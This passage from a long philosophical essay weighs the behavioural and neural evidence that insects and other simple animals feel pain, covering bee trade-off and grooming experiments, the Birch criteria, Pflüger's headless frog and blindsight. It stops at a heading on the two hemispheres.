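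Their claim about access also depends on a more demanding definition than Block's, which does not require communication. A bee might remember a flower, visit it when the colony needs nectar and avoid it after an attack. The bee may have no idea how any other creature represents it, so Bennett and colleagues would say that it lacks access. On Block's definition, the bee's memory may be available widely enough to count as access-conscious. If so, and if the bee also has experiences, it lacks reflection rather than access.

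## What insect behaviour shows about feeling

Researchers usually test for feeling in insects without first choosing a theory of experience. They take something that people do when they feel pain or pleasure, and that a reflex would not produce, and test whether an insect does it too. A marker is a behaviour or neural feature that they treat as evidence of sentience in this way.

A person who touches a hot stove pulls away before it hurts. The pain that follows drives the person to protect the wound and avoid the same mistake, as researchers who study crickets point out in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. Pulling away is therefore a poor marker of pain compared with nursing the hand.

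Most of these experiments are designed to rule out a reflex. But Sloman's purely reactive systems can do many things that a reflex can't, so showing that a bee's behaviour isn't a reflex doesn't by itself show that the bee does more than react. A creature that merely reacts might still have feelings, so for each marker we need to ask whether feeling helps to explain the behaviour.

### Heat against sugar

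In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bees would put up with harmful heat for better food. They let 41 bumblebees forage, one at a time, among four feeders. Two feeders of one colour held a 40% sugar solution, and two of another colour held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After each bee had made several trips, the experimenters heated the first pair of feeders to 55 °C.

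When all the feeders were equally sweet, heating some of them reduced their share of the bees' meals from 50% to 30%. Bees were more willing to use the heated feeders when the unheated ones were less sweet. They landed without feeding 2.45 times per trip at the start and 1.09 times by the end, which suggests that they had learned to choose by colour or position. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the trade-off happens in the brain and not only in the heat sensors. The evidence that heat made bees more sensitive to the quality of the alternative is fairly weak (p = 0.039), and every bee encountered the heated feeders second, so experience may have contributed.

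A purely reactive bee could behave like this by storing one number for each colour. Suppose each percentage point of sugar adds 0.1 to the number and heat subtracts 0.85. The bee chooses a colour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is that colour's number minus the other's. When no feeders are heated, it takes about 95% of its meals from the 40% feeders if the alternative is 10% sugar, and 50% if the alternative is equally sweet. When the 40% feeders are heated, the figures are 90% and 30%. So heat makes more difference when the alternative is sweeter, as in the experiment. The bee doesn't have to imagine being burned, and the calculation works whether or not the heat hurts.

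Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, describe such trade-offs as involving an "evaluative common currency", a single scale for harms and rewards. In people, pleasure and displeasure seem to provide this scale. This is only a weak reason to think that a bee's scale might be felt too, because a nervous system can add and subtract signals that are not felt. Biologists have also found trade-offs in the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, although the worms were responding to what they sensed at the time and not to learned colours.

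In *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, Elwood (2025) argues that a nociceptive reflex can't explain a change in priorities that long outlasts the harm. Crustaceans given electric shocks inside a dark shelter left it and later avoided it, whereas those shocked in the open used shelters more. He is right that a reflex can't explain this, but a reactive system that remembers where the shock happened could change its priorities in the same way.

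### Looking after an injury

Insects may feel pain even if they carry on as normal after terrible injuries. People used to argue otherwise, citing cases such as male mantids that continue to mate while the female eats them. Gibbons and Sarlak (2020), in *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates*, reply that hunger also makes chickens, cats and rats react less to harmful stimuli, and nobody infers that those animals never feel pain. The jewel wasp's sting makes a cockroach less responsive to shocks, but drugs that block opioids partly reverse this, so the venom may contain something like a painkiller. Insects can also reduce their own responses. Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues (2025), in *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent 'sphinx' state*, found that tobacco hornworms curl up after a gentle disturbance and then respond less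 to harmful stimuli, and that they need their brains to enter this state.

Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested whether insects tend an injured part. They touched 30 bees on one antenna with a probe at 65 °C, touched 28 others with an unheated probe, and left 24 untouched. In the next two minutes, bees groomed a burned antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. With the unheated probe, the figures were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds. Over the full 25 minutes of observation, however, bees in both groups groomed the touched antenna more than the other, and heat made no detectable difference.

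*Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, published by Thomas White and colleagues in May 2026, describes a similar experiment on a farmed species. Each cricket experienced heat, an unheated touch and no touch on different occasions, and the experiment was fully blinded. The crickets, too, directed their grooming at the heated antenna.

A reactive system could groom a hot antenna with only a connection from each antenna to the movements that clean it, with stronger stimulation causing longer grooming. Fruit flies have neurons that produce antennal grooming when experimenters stimulate them. Gibbons and colleagues answer that the bee's response must involve its brain, because signals from the antenna go straight there. They add that in people, touching the sore place can reduce pain even when an illusion causes the pain without harming the skin. This suggests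 that self-touch acts on pain itself in humans, which gives some support to the same explanation in bees. But a bee might also groom a hot antenna for longer because heat is a stronger stimulus than a light touch.

Longer-lasting changes are harder to dismiss as a passing reaction. Vorjans and colleagues found mixed evidence of such a change in ants. Four days after their feet were burned, the ants started moving more at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did, but they sped up only at a higher one. Vorjans and colleagues also describe fruit flies that became oversensitive to heat for three weeks after losing a leg. Headless flies couldn't complete the escape, so the response needed the brain. But the injury had killed neurons that normally inhibit the escape circuit, which explains why the flies escaped at lower temperatures whether or not they felt anything.

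### Pessimism, optimism and play

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when the evidence is unclear. Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, looked for something similar in honeybees. They taught bees that one mixture of two odours meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine or a weaker sugar solution. Then they shook half the bees for a minute to simulate an attack on the hive by a predator such as a honey badger. They tested all the bees with the two learned mixtures and three in between.

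The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 unshaken ones to extend their mouthparts to the bad mixture and to the new mixture most like it. They responded to the good mixture as often as before. A separate group of shaken bees had less dopamine, octopamine and serotonin in their blood. Bateson and colleagues conclude that shaken bees expect more punishment, and that it would be inconsistent to call dogs anxious on this evidence but not bees. They don't claim that the bees have unpleasant feelings.

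The biggest effect was on an odour the bees had already learned, not on the most ambiguous one, so "pessimism" may not be the best description. If shaking raised the level of stimulation a bee needed before extending its mouthparts, it would suppress weak responses and leave strong ones unchanged. A chemical change could do this without giving the bee a mood it could feel. The point about dogs is fair for this test, but we also have other evidence about dogs, including that their brains are much more like ours.

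Chittka and colleagues describe a test of "optimism" in which bumblebees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one did not. A surprise reward then made them fly faster to a turquoise target, whose colour is between the two. *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, a reply from 2017, attributes this to appetite, since other work had shown that an unexpected reward makes bees keener to feed. Chittka and colleagues object that such motivation is itself a mental state. But "motivation" can also mean just a signal that makes feeding more likely, which a purely reactive fly has.

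Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, designed a better test. Their bumblebees learned that one colour meant a large reward in one chamber and another colour meant a small reward in a second chamber. When shown an intermediate colour, the bees had to enter one of the chambers to show which reward they expected, so a stressed bee that had only lost interest wouldn't look pessimistic. Stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often, which makes a change in judgement a more plausible explanation than a loss of appetite. But Procenko and colleagues also analysed the choices with signal detection theory, a mathematical model in which a noisy signal triggers one response above a cut-off and another below it. Stress could move that cut-off in a creature that didn't know it was stressed.

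*Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026) discusses evidence that one bumblebee's emotional state can affect another's. If the evidence holds up, these states affect more than how a harnessed bee responds to odours. It would not settle whether bees feel these states, since one bee's behaviour could change another's cut-off for responding without either of them feeling anything.

Play has attracted more attention than any of these results. In 2022, Samadi Dona and colleagues reported that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without getting food for it. Chittka and colleagues note that bees soon gave up on flowers without food but rolled balls more as time went on, and that young bees rolled more than old ones, as expected of play in mammals. Dona and colleagues also gave bees access to a chamber of one colour that held balls and an empty chamber of another colour. Once the balls were gone,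 the bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had held them.

This is good evidence that rolling balls is rewarding for bees, in the sense that they will learn to seek it out, but it is less clear that they enjoy it. Evolution might have given young bees a tendency to repeat any action that moves an object, because this trains them to handle flowers, and a reactive learning system would then strengthen whatever led to the action. People, too, can want something without enjoying it, as when someone addicted to a drug keeps seeking it long after the pleasure has faded. Chittka and colleagues could reply that we usually take play in young mammals to be fun, and that the simplest assumption is that evolution motivated bees in the same way. Whether that is the simplest assumption depends on how likely one already thought it was that bees have feelings.

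Cockroaches developed learned helplessness even without their heads, which is a reason for caution about inferring feeling from insect behaviour. But that result doesn't discredit every experiment on intact insects. In some of them, antidepressants relieve the helpless state, which Chittka and colleagues think would be unlikely if the brain were disconnected. A drug can relieve a state that isn't felt, but helplessness in intact insects seems to involve more than it does in headless cockroaches.

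### Eight criteria

Any single marker is weak evidence of feeling, so several research groups combine them. In 2021, Birch and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding when people should take precautions against causing an animal pain. The first four are mainly about the nervous system, and the other four are about behaviour.

| Criterion | How a purely reactive system could meet it |
|---|---|
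| Neurons that detect harmful stimuli | With a suitable sensor |
| Brain regions that combine several senses | By merging signals, without comparing possible actions |
| Pathways from the first to the second | By sending damage signals to the same place |
| Painkillers or the body's own chemicals alter responses to harm | If they suppress the circuit that triggers escape |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | With a stored value for each option |
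| Flexible care of an injured part | With a map linking body parts to grooming movements |
| Learning to avoid harm | By changing the strength of connections |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | If lowering a damage signal reinforces whatever the animal has just done |

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied these criteria to six orders of insects. According to a summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, adult Diptera (flies and mosquitoes) and Blattodea (cockroaches and termites) met six of the eight criteria with high or very high confidence. The framework counts five or more as strong evidence. Decapod crustaceans such as crabs had met five in an earlier review. Adult bees and ants, butterflies and moths, and crickets and grasshoppers met three or four, and beetles met fewer.

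These scores partly reflect how much research there has been. A low rating means there is little good evidence on a criterion, not that the insects fail it. The order that includes bees has since reached five because of the antenna experiment, and ScienceAlert reports that crickets have reached five for the same reason. Almost nobody has tested whether insects seek painkillers. In a 2017 experiment by Julia Groening and colleagues, injured honeybees did not choose morphine more than uninjured ones, which is evidence against pain if morphine works as a painkiller in bees.

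### How much of the evidence comes from termites

Termites share the score of six because they belong to the same order as cockroaches. But Barrett and colleagues say that most of the data within each order came from one or two species, and Chittka Lab, summarising the review, credits "flies and cockroaches" with meeting six criteria. The main evidence cited for the order comes from cockroaches. *Nociceptive Pathway in the Cockroach Periplaneta americana* (2019) traces damage signals in the American cockroach, and experiments in which insects learned to avoid places where they were shocked used the same species. The experiments on termite learning were published after the review and tested an association with sugar and an aversion to repellent odours.

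The evidence for wound care in Blattodea also looks weak. Fischer and colleagues list flexible self-protection among the criteria the order meets. But Gibbons and colleagues wrote in their antenna paper that no one had previously measured self-protection directed at a harmed site in any insect, and that a report of cockroaches grooming a punctured abdomen had no control group. Without this criterion, the order would still meet five criteria, which is enough to count as strong evidence.

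How well the result applies to termites depends on the trait. Fischer and colleagues note that every insect studied so far has genes for the channels that detect harmful stimuli, so termites very probably have nociceptors. Behaviour can change much faster. In one subfamily of bees, social living evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times. A termite worker's survival also does less to pass on its genes than a solitary cockroach's does, so we might expect termites to have lost some self-protective behaviour. Ants are a partial counterexample. They also sacrifice themselves for the colony, yet Vorjans and colleagues found that injured ants became more sensitive to heat. The six criteria therefore give a result about cockroaches that makes pain in termites somewhat more likely.

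### Adding up the markers

Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, say that each criterion an insect meets adds to the case that it feels pain. How much it adds depends on whether the criteria are independent. Suppose the initial probability that an insect is sentient is 10%, and a sentient insect is 1.5 times as likely to meet each criterion as one that isn't. Meeting five independent criteria would raise the probability to about 46%. But if all five result from having a brain that collects signals and learns from them, meeting all five may be little more evidence than meeting one, which would raise the probability only to about 14%.

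Another difficulty is that creatures without consciousness meet many of the criteria. Fischer and colleagues discuss a test that uses spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants, unconscious people, and mammals and birds with much of the brain removed. Unconscious people meet the first four criteria, rats with much of the brain removed protect injuries flexibly, and cats in a similar condition learn simple associations.

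The unconscious people are a less serious problem than they seem, because they keep the capacity to feel, which the criteria are supposed to detect. The rats and cats are a more serious problem, unless some of them feel something, as Merker might argue of any with intact midbrains. Fischer and colleagues accept that meeting five criteria doesn't guarantee sentience or even make it more likely than not. They defend the threshold as a guide to caution, and point out that when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, the evidence about birds would have met only three criteria.

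### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka looked for one ability that would indicate many others, and chose what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of sights, smells or actions, connect events separated by a gap in time, revise the value it gives something, and build new learning on old. They argue that this requires capacities that most theories of consciousness mention, such as combining the senses, selective attention, holding information over time and distinguishing itself from the world. They regard the learning as a sign that evolution had put the necessary parts together, not as consciousness itself.

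Insects show several of these abilities, but a list that combines species can look impressive even if no single species has them all. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies can learn to avoid an odour after one pairing with a shock and still avoid it a day later. They can also learn this association when there is a gap between the odour and the shock, which is called trace conditioning. Cockroaches and honeybees learn to avoid places where they were shocked, and several insects can relearn a task after the experimenter swaps the good and bad cues. The known evidence from termites covers only simpler associations.

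A reactive system could manage much of this. To link an odour to a shock that follows after a gap, it would need a signal that fades slowly once the odour disappears and is still present when the shock comes. If the odours' outcomes were swapped, it could unlearn the old connection and learn the new one. If it got faster with each swap, it might just have become quicker to change its connections after a surprise. Changing the value of a reward is a better test, provided the animal can't relearn by trial and error. Suppose a bee learns that an odour leads to sugar, and later falls ill after drinking the sugar without the odour. If it ignores the odour at their next encounter, it probably remembers what the odour leads to, not just how to respond to it. That is closer to planning, but the bee could still be following a chain of associations without comparing possible futures.

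Chittka and colleagues think, as Forel and his contemporaries did, that basic associative learning is far from sufficient as a test for consciousness. Albrecht Bethe, one of Forel's opponents, regarded memory as good evidence of consciousness, but denied that insects had any.

Ginsburg and Jablonka could accept that each component has a reactive explanation and reply that the combination is what matters. But their argument would then assume that whatever makes the combination conscious in humans and other animals also applies to insects. The list of components resembles what first-order theorists look for, but someone who thinks experience requires reflection would say that the list leaves out reflection, the most important part.

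### What seeing consciously makes easier

Birch's facilitation hypothesis offers a way to test for experience without choosing between those theories. The hypothesis is that people find a group of tasks easier when they perceive something consciously rather than unconsciously. The group might include trace conditioning, relearning after two cues swap meanings, and recognising by sight something learned by touch. In some trace conditioning experiments, for example, a gap separated a tone from a puff of air, and people learned to blink at the tone only if they noticed that it predicted the puff.

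To apply this to bees, researchers would first test whether bees can do these tasks, then make the stimuli harder to perceive, perhaps by masking them. If the abilities all disappeared together while simpler responses to the same stimuli remained, bees would seem to have two ways of perceiving that differ as conscious and unconscious perception do in people. This would be much better evidence than a list of clever things bees can do, because it would compare each bee with itself.

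An experiment on monkeys supports the method. In 2021, Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues gave people and rhesus monkeys a task in which a cue on one side of a screen indicated that a target would appear on the other. When people could see the cue, they learned to look to the opposite side and found the target quickly. A cue too brief for them to notice drew them towards its own side and slowed them down. Monkeys showed the same reversal. In people, the reversal matches what they say they saw, so it is reasonable to think that monkeys consciously see the longer cue and not the shorter one.

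A reactive system might reverse its behaviour in the same way if weak signals reached only a circuit that turns towards movement, while strong ones also reached a circuit with a learned rule. This is not much of a problem for studies of monkeys, because their visual systems are so similar to ours, but with bees we would have to rely more on the behaviour alone. Several abilities that appeared together would be harder to explain this way than one reversal, unless they all depended on signal strength. To rule that out, researchers would need two stimuli that bees detect equally well but that differ in whether they produce the whole set of abilities, like the images that Lau and Passingham used with people.

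### Adamo's robots and Andrews's presumption

Adamo doubts that any of this evidence is about feeling. In *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), she argues that we know of no neural or behavioural sign of the emotional side of pain in insects, and that robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. If we don't credit those robots with pain, she suggests, such behaviour can't be enough to credit insects with it either.

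Defenders of markers can reply that bees, unlike robots built to imitate pain, weren't designed to convince us. Bees also share with us some of the ancestry, chemistry and biological needs that might explain why feelings evolved. So the same behaviour can be better evidence of feeling in a bee than in a robot. But this reply depends on what we already believe about evolution and feeling, so the behaviour itself is weaker evidence than the list of criteria suggests. According to Fischer and colleagues, Adamo takes precautions with insects in her own laboratory despite her doubts.

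The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in a 2024 paper that scientists should presume that all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs. She objects that markers derived from humans and similar animals can be evidence that a creature is conscious, but their absence is poor evidence that it isn't. Fischer and colleagues accept part of this and recommend that researchers distinguish a lack of evidence for a trait from evidence that the trait is absent. In *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, Andrews and Miller also argue that we can't know what consciousness requires until we know which beings have it.

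That last claim is too strong, because we can compare conscious and unconscious perception in people without settling which animals are conscious. The presumption may still be a useful policy for research, since scientists who assumed that worms and jellyfish felt nothing would have little reason to look for evidence that they did. But adopting it wouldn't tell us whether a particular worm feels anything.

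Andrews and Miller's own account of evolution also creates a problem for the presumption, because it seems to exclude the simplest reactive creatures. They suggest that consciousness became useful when animals began to move flexibly and had to predict what members of their group would do. Before that, on their account, external stimuli caused movement directly, without memory or representation, and there was no consciousness, or at least no use for it. They describe living sponges, which have no neurons, as sensing and acting about as slowly as those early creatures, so it is hard to see why the presumption should cover them.

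### What the markers separate

The best of these experiments separate local reflexes from responses that depend on the brain, and fixed responses from those that change with needs and experience. That is enough to show that insects do more than react by reflex. A few of the markers also give some evidence of how well an insect integrates information. A bee that grooms its burned antenna must register where the harm occurred, and a bee that weighs heat against sugar must combine information about both. Neither behaviour requires a full model of the bee's surroundings, and navigation is better evidence of whether insects have one.

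None of the markers requires planning or reflection. A shaken bee can avoid an ambiguous odour without noticing that it is anxious, just as a person in a bad mood may snap at a friend before realising what mood they are in. So if the markers are evidence of feeling, they are evidence of feeling without reflection. A higher-order theorist would discount all of them because they don't require reflection, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't change that.

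It is also hard to use any of these methods to distinguish a bad feeling from an unfelt state that represents something as bad. Carruthers's account of valence allows for such unfelt states, and either kind of state would make an insect avoid heat, guard a wound and expect less reward. Birch's method has the best chance of separating them, because it looks for a difference between two ways of perceiving that people can report in themselves.

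Few of even the simpler experiments have been done on termites. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a review from September 2026, finds that researchers have tested only three invertebrates for optimism and pessimism: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies. Researchers could offer termites a choice between good wood beyond a hot passage and poor wood beyond a cool one, using odours where the bumblebee experiment used colours. If the termites put up with more heat for better wood, they would match the bumblebees on one marker, but a stored number for each odour would explain their choices equally well.

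## Whether older forms of awareness persist beneath newer ones

The human spinal cord, brainstem and midbrain are organized much like those of fish and frogs, and they are far older than the large cortex above them. If simple animals can have experiences without reflecting on them, what happened to that capacity when their descendants evolved brains that plan and reflect?

An older form of awareness may have survived as an ingredient of our own experience. When a cook burns a hand, the pain may be much like what a fish feels, although the cook can also name it, worry about a blister and decide to buy oven gloves. A stranger possibility is hidden experience, which occurs in part of a nervous system but is inaccessible to the part that reports experiences. If a flame touches the foot of someone with a severed spinal cord, they feel nothing, but the cord below the injury still makes the leg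 pull away. Perhaps there is pain below the injury that the person never knows about.

The burned cook is no evidence for hidden experience, because the cook feels the burn and can say so.

### An old alarm in a newer brain

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, defend a version of the ingredient claim. They call the oldest kind of consciousness basic arousal, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other simple feelings that doesn't require focused attention. Its function is to raise an alarm. A body normally corrects its temperature gradually, for example by sweating, but this is too slow for an animal that has run into a fire, so the alarm overrides it and makes the animal flee. They accept that an unconscious mechanism could do this, but think the felt pain also makes the animal look after the injury and teaches it, after a single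 burn, to avoid whatever hurts.

General alertness came later. It lets an animal choose what to attend to, such as a sound rather than a sight, and so learn more specific things about its surroundings. According to Newen and Montemayor, this is ordinary human consciousness, and mice have it too. Their third type, reflexive consciousness, involves representing one's own or someone else's beliefs and desires. But they count only two kinds of experience, because they think noticing one's own desire is just general alertness directed at oneself. On this view, reflection gives a creature new things to be aware of but not a new way of feeling, whereas higher-order theories hold that there is no feeling without reflection.

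Their theory implies that the oldest type still operates in us. A waiter may hold on to a painfully hot plate because he could lose his job for dropping it, but he will drop it if it is hot enough. This shows that an old alarm can still overrule a newer system, but not that the alarm is felt. Sloman's alarm mechanism could also interrupt the waiter's plan, and nothing in its design requires feeling.

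To show that evolution retained basic arousal rather than rebuilding it in the cortex, we would need evidence that the old structures still produce the feeling. If the cortex now produces it, as Mallatt and Feinberg suggest it partly does in mammals, the midbrain might supply only a signal that the cortex turns into pain. Evidence of retention would include simple feelings that survive when the newer parts stop working and disappear when only the older parts are damaged.

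Newen and Montemayor cite Merker's children with hydranencephaly and a 2020 experiment in which Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke up, then lost consciousness again as soon as the stimulation stopped. While awake they reacted to painful and other stimuli, but Newen and Montemayor say they were not alert enough for tasks that need focused attention. This looks like basic arousal without general alertness, but the monkeys still had a cortex, and the title of Redinbaugh and colleagues' paper attributes the effect to the thalamus's "layer-specific control of cortex". The experiment is therefore better evidence that the older kind of consciousness can occur without the newer kind than that the older kind depends on older brain tissue.

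### The persistence argument

The case for hidden experience begins with a simple animal:

1. In some simple animal, a certain mechanism is enough for experience.
2. A relevantly similar mechanism still operates in us.
3. Adding further layers of processing above the mechanism does not end the experience.
4. Therefore, the mechanism still produces experience in us.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the experience is hidden. Merker thinks the midbrain is the centre of the experience we report, so on his view premises 1 to 3 may all be true without a second subject. To show that the experience is hidden, the argument needs a further premise that the reporting part of the brain can't access the old mechanism's experience.

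The argument also can't persuade anyone who doubts that simple animals feel anything, because premise 1 assumes that at least one of them does. Premise 2 is easier to defend for fish and frogs, whose midbrains share an evolutionary origin with ours, than for insects, whose brains at most perform a similar function with different structures.

The layers of a brain constantly send signals to one another, and a newer layer can change what an older one does. Premise 3 is plausible if we instead think of the layers as separate, since adding a second frog to a tank would not stop the first from feeling pain.

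Newer parts of the brain may suppress older forms of awareness. Newborn babies grip anything that touches their palms. This reflex fades as the cortex matures, and it can return in adults whose frontal lobes are damaged, so healthy adults seem to keep the circuit but suppress it. In Sprague's experiments, cats began to respond again to objects on one side after he damaged part of the midbrain, which suggests that something similar can happen to vision.

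The older part may also come to depend on the newer one. After an injury cuts the spinal cord, reflexes below the cut disappear. In frogs they return within minutes, but in people they can take weeks. The human cord apparently relies much more on signals from the brain than the frog's does, so an ancestor's cord may have been able to do things on its own that ours cannot.

The older part may instead take on a different function. Two of the tiny bones in a mammal's middle ear descend from bones that formed the jaw joint in its distant ancestors, and they now transmit sound. Similarly, a midbrain circuit that once produced a complete experience might now only help to aim the eyes.

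Premise 3 may still be true, but we can't assume it holds for a mechanism just because the mechanism is still there. We would need to know that, once connected to the rest of the system, the mechanism kept the features that made it sufficient for experience in the simple animal.

### The headless frog

For half a century, physiologists asked whether an old part of a nervous system can feel by itself. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger argued that the spinal cord produces consciousness independently of the brain. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Alexander Klein, 2016; not the Klein who works with Barron) describes Pflüger's best-known experiment. The experimenter hangs up a frog without a working brain and touches its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid. The frog wipes off the acid with one of its feet. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies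 the acid again. The frog typically uses another foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface, rather than waving the stump.

Pflüger took the change of method as a sign of purpose, and purpose as a sign of consciousness. Huxley, in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), quotes him as accepting the consequence that a kitten with a divided spinal cord "has two souls", one in front of the cut and one behind it.

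Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system might have learned these movements before it lost its brain. They would then look purposive only because they were complicated. But headless frogs also solve problems they can hardly have met before. If someone puts acid on one leg and holds it straight out at a right angle to the body, the frog slowly raises its other leg into the same odd position and wipes the acid away. It can do this even when the cut is so low that the frog no longer breathes.

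A purely reactive spinal cord could switch feet without training or choice. Suppose acid on the right thigh strongly excites the right leg and weakly excites the left. The signal stops if the right foot removes the acid, but if that foot is missing, the signal continues and builds up until the left leg moves too. *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874) reports something that fits this explanation: a frog whose leg someone is holding will "by and by" use the other one. Reaching a leg in an unusual position is harder to explain, because the cord has to combine the place of the irritation with the positions of both legs. So it may have something like a simple model of the frog's body. By Klein and Barron's standard that would not be enough for experience, since a cord without a brain cannot represent where things are around the frog.

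Frogs that kept more of the brain could do more. A frog missing only its cerebral hemispheres sat still until disturbed, but if the hand under it slowly tilted, it climbed over the edge and settled on the other side.

Pflüger's main ally was the English writer and physiologist George Henry Lewes. He argued that he could find in a brainless frog any outward sign of sensation his opponents chose. He said they therefore had to accept either that brainless frogs feel or that nobody has reason to think intact ones do. In one experiment he cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down. When he irritated the front half, the frog crawled with its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes said that if the hind legs' stillness in the first case showed that they had no will of their own, then the front legs had none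 either, since they lay still in the second.

Huxley answered with the case of a man with a severed spinal cord. The man's legs draw up vigorously when someone tickles his feet, but he feels nothing. Huxley concluded that the cord below the injury is not conscious, and that a frog's is therefore probably not conscious either. He admitted that he could not logically refute someone who insisted that the cord had its own consciousness but no way of making it known to the brain. But he thought that nobody could prove this, and that we should treat what never appears as if it didn't exist.

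The man's testimony is weaker evidence than Huxley thought. He speaks with his brain, which receives nothing from below the injury. He would report feeling nothing whether or not his spinal cord felt something, so his report doesn't favor either view. Inferring from a man's cord to a frog's is also risky, because a frog's cord can do so much more on its own. That difference gives a little support to Pflüger's view that a frog's cord can feel, but it counts against the persistence of such feeling in humans, because our cord might have lost the ability as it came to depend on the brain.

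William James thought that such arguments could go on forever, since one can "either level up or level down". If the brain is conscious, perhaps the spinal cord is too, and if the cord behaves intelligently without consciousness, perhaps the brain does as well. Alexander Klein argues that no experiment ever settled the matter. Most physiologists had sided with Huxley by the end of the century because reflex explanations of behaviour had led to so much productive research. In 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon was still teaching students to perform Pflüger's experiment, but he wrote in his textbook, with almost no argument, that purposive movements need not be intended. The general agreement that headless frogs feel nothing therefore rests less on evidence about frogs than one might expect. Purposive movement was also a poor marker of consciousness, since a purely reactive system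 can produce so much of it.

### Whether blindsight is blind

A frog without its cerebral hemispheres seemed blind to Huxley, yet if someone put a book between it and the light and then irritated its hind end, it jumped past the book to one side. People with blindsight are similar in some ways, and researchers can ask them what they see. On the usual view, they respond to things they do not experience. A defender of hidden experience could say that an older visual pathway does experience those things, but the part of the person that speaks has no access to that experience.

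Phillips (2021) rejects both interpretations in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. He thinks the patients themselves have faint and peculiar visual experiences, which they are reluctant to describe as seeing. Much of his evidence comes from a patient known as GY, who lost nearly all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. GY says he lost all his vision to the right and used to walk into lamp-posts, but in some experiments he can almost always tell which way something on that side is moving.

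Phillips's explanation depends on the difference between asking people whether they saw something and making them choose between two options. To say whether they saw something, people have to decide how strong a signal must be to count as seeing. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY sets this criterion very high, at about 1.87 standard deviations above the neutral point halfway between signal and noise. Suppose a flash raises the average strength of his visual signal by one standard deviation. He would then say "yes" on only about 9% of the trials with a flash and 1% of those without. If he instead had to say which of two intervals contained the flash, he could pick the one with the stronger signal and would be right about 76% of the time. GY would therefore look blind in the first test and sighted in the second, even with the same signal.

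This calculation shows that caution could produce the results, but not that the weak signals are experiences. Phillips's case that they are experiences relies partly on what GY says. GY has described moving things on his blind side as like "a black shadow moving on a black background", and once suggested that his awareness of a faint stimulus should score "minus one or minus two". If there are degrees of what he calls unawareness, some of them are probably dim awareness. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth found a faint moving texture that looked to GY, when shown on his sighted side, like a moving bar on his blind side. He judged the direction of each about equally well. People with normal vision sometimes describe very brief stimuli in terms similar to GY's.

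In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), Michel and Lau reply that this explanation fits some studies but not several of the key findings taken together. They accept that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli, but say that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than we would expect from the patient's ability to discriminate. They also doubt that a cautious criterion always affects only what people report. If the criterion is partly perceptual, a patient with a high one may also see less.

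Phillips's view seems quite plausible for GY and movement, because GY's descriptions match his performance well. It's much less certain that the view applies to every patient and stimulus. According to the review *Visual experience and blindsight*, published remarks about what patients still experience are often contradictory. Phillips himself notes that GY may be unusually cautious.

If Phillips is right, blindsight is a weaker objection to Klein and Barron than it seemed, because we could not assume that patients lack experience of what they deny seeing. But GY's case would not support hidden experience either, since he can access his dim impressions and, with encouragement, describe them. Phillips (2021) goes further in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* and argues that we should assume all perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. If we then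 found that a person could not access some perception, this assumption would imply hidden experience. Phillips could avoid that conclusion by denying that the process is perception.

### The letters that nobody reports

Block's best-known evidence that experience exceeds access comes from healthy people. In experiments that George Sperling published in 1960, people saw a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They typically said they had seen all or nearly all the letters, but they could name only about four. In later trials, Sperling sounded a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to report. They could name about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose. Since they didn't know the row in advance, they must have briefly retained information about at least nine of the twelve letters.

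Block thinks people experience nearly all the letters but can access only a few, because the others fade before they can name them. They might instead experience the grid as full of letters without experiencing most of them as particular letters, just as a person looking at a crowd sees many faces without seeing each well enough to recognise it. The tone would then prompt them to use stored information that they had not yet experienced in detail. Both accounts are consistent with Sperling's results, which show that the information was there. Block's account has the advantage of accepting people's reports that they saw the letters, but they may be reporting a general impression rather than twelve distinct shapes.

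Even if Block is right, the unreported letters are hidden only in a mild sense. They belong to the same person who names the other letters, and that person could have reported any of them if the tone had been different. By contrast, no tone would let the brain report anything felt by a severed spinal cord. So one can agree with Block about the letters and still think that experience must be available, at least in principle, to the rest of the creature's mind.

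### Two hemispheres

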